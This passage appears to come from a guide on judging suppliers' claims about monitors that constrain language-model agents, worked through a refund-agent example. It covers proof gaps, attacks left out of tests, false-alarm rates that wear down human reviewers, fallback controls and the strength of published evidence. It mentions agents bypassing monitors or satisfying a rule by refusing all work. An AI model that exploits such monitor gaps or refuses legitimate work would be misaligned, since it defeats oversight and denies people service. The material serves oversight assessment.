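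The supplier can rule out the simplest of these failures by showing a run in which the agent does useful work, such as the refund agent approving the full 60 dollars that the guard allows. One run is weak evidence, since an agent whose monitor allows only one refund a year could also produce it. The supplier should therefore also report what share of legitimate requests the agent completes.

The assessor can also break the system on purpose and see whether the proof fails, as Soni did with a model checker. Deleting 40c from the guard should make it fail. Fonseca and colleagues tried this on IronFleet, whose code ensured that a server carried out a repeated request only once. They disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require the protection. The developers replied that they had known about the omission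 and did not consider the protection part of the property they had claimed to prove, but an application that relied on it could still have gone wrong.

A bad answer reports no violations in 10,000 runs without saying how many refunds the agent paid.

### Which cases did the test leave out?

A good answer starts with every case the testers collected and accounts for each one they dropped. Suppose the supplier collects 400 attacks and excludes 100 because the monitor doesn't support them, and the monitor blocks the other 300. That is 100% of the supported attacks, but the success rate over all 400 could be anywhere from 75% to 100%. Tether's perfect score likewise covered only attacks it could trace and model. "We blocked every supported attack" is a bad answer unless the supplier also defines "supported" and says how many attacks it excluded.

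Even without exclusions, 300 successes in a row against randomly sampled attacks would show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers don't choose at random, so an assessor should ask whether anyone designed attacks specifically against the finished monitor. The assessor should also ask whether the testers wrote the rules before or after seeing the test cases.

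### How often does the monitor block harmless work?

The effect of a 5% false-alarm rate depends on how common violations are. Suppose the refund agent makes 10,000 proposals a month, and the monitor catches every violation but also blocks 5% of harmless proposals.

| Violations among 10,000 proposals | Harmless proposals blocked | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 450 | 69% |
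| 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 10 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1 | about 500 | 0.2% |

An employee has to review about 510 alarms a month to find ten violations. At two minutes each, this takes 17 hours, and after dozens of false alarms in a row, the employee may start approving everything. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

The formula behind the table is

share of real alarms = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

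where p is the share of proposals that are violations, d is the share of violations that the monitor detects, and f is the false-alarm rate. A test set in which half the cases are attacks has p = 0.5. With d = 1 and f = 0.05, 95% of the alarms in that test are real, which says little about a shop where p is 0.001. A good answer therefore gives d and f separately and estimates p from real use. A bad answer gives only the overall accuracy.

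The assessor also has to know whether the 5% refers to proposals or to whole tasks. If a harmless task takes 20 proposals and each independently has a 5% chance of being blocked, the monitor interrupts 64% of such tasks at least once.

The supplier should keep a separate count of the refunds that the guard blocks to preserve the 40-dollar reserve. Only a different rule or a shorter dispute period would reduce the number blocked for this reason, so a more accurate detector would not help.

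### What happens when an assumption fails?

For each important assumption, the supplier should say how anyone would notice if it failed, how long that would take, who would respond, and how much the shop could lose in the meantime. Results from a practice run are better evidence than a written plan. Saying that the assumption cannot fail is a bad answer, and so is offering a fallback that relies on the failed component.

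Balancer reduced its loss by about 38%, based on figures in its own report. Trail of Bits recommends automatic alerts and secondary controls, such as limits on the rate of withdrawals, delays before large changes and a way to pause the system. These measures can reduce the harm from a flaw nobody anticipated.

The shop could add a control of this kind outside its own software. Suppose the bank agrees to pay out at most 60 dollars in refunds a day, whatever the monitor has approved. If the monitor fails completely on the first day, refunds and the chargeback together take at most 100 dollars, so the account doesn't fall below 0. The shop then has until the next day's payment to notice the error. This protection depends on the bank's limit working, but the same fault is unlikely to disable both the limit and the monitor.

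### The refund claim in seven questions

The table applies the questions to the claim "this refund agent cannot overdraw the account".

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the proof establish? | b ≥ 0 in every reachable state, starting from 100 dollars, with one possible chargeback of 40 dollars and the guard q + x + 40c ≤ b | "The agent is formally verified" |
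| Does every effect pass the monitor? | Attempts to write to the refund database directly fail, and every bank payment matches a logged approval | "Its instructions forbid anything else" |
| What is in the trusted base? | A list that includes the proof tool, the database, the payment system's handling of repeated requests, and the source of b and c | "Only the hardware" |
| Could refusing everything satisfy the rule? | The agent can refund 60 dollars at the start, and the proof fails without 40c | "No overdrafts so far" |
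| Which cases did the test leave out? | Results for lost replies, simultaneous approvals and bank fees, or a statement that nobody tested them | "It passed every supported case" |
| How often does it block harmless work? | The share of legitimate refunds that it refused or delayed in real use | "It is 95% accurate" |
| What if an assumption fails? | Regular comparison with the bank's records, a daily limit at the bank, and someone who can add money | "That cannot happen" |

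If the supplier can provide this evidence, the shop can defend the narrower claim that the balance will not fall below 0 as long as every refund passes through the monitor, the recorded values match the bank's, and the only other charge is one chargeback of at most 40 dollars. The shop can check each of these conditions. The claim does not rule out other losses, such as the 500 dollars of gift cards.

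### How strong is the evidence on language-model agents?

Suppliers may also cite published research. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and graded the evidence for nine main claims using GRADE, a system from medicine for rating confidence in a body of evidence. Each claim started at High and lost one level for each of these problems it had: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, tests too far removed from real use, and too little data. Two claims ended at Moderate and seven at Very Low, the lowest of the four levels.

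The two claims rated Moderate are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark, and that language models produce valid syntax more than 90% of the time when they translate requirements into temporal logic. Neither claim shows that a monitor works. The seven claims rated Very Low include the perfect compliance of agents under run-time rules in closed domains, the early warnings from ProbGuard, and the verifier tax. Most of the seven rest on a single study.

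A grade of Very Low means that better studies would probably produce substantially different figures, though the claim may still be broadly true. The grades apply to measurements, such as a published percentage of blocked attacks that a supplier quotes. The proof that b − q ≥ 40c does not need to be replicated by experiment.

The ratings started at High, which was generous, because GRADE's own guidelines start observational studies at Low, two levels down. Dantas and colleagues suggest that readers who prefer this stricter standard lower every rating by only one level. Starting at Low would put all nine claims at Very Low, because even the two rated Moderate had already lost a level for a specific problem.

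The review also has weaknesses. One person selected the studies, and the team did not register its plan in advance or keep the individual screening records. In September 2026, three team members repeated the search and independently screened the 37 records it returned. They agreed well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. However, the new search found only 13 of the original 38 studies, and all three screeners judged three of those 13 outside the review's scope. They also identified 11 relevant papers that the review did not include, 10 of which were available when the first search was done.

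The review's main search ended on May 29, 2026, and did not cover companies' internal systems. Its data also seems to contain at least one error. The review states that no included study reports how enforcement affects the total time for a task, but Kamath and colleagues report this for Agent-C. The missing papers could change some of the grades, but more studies in simulated shops and households would not show how the monitors perform in real ones.
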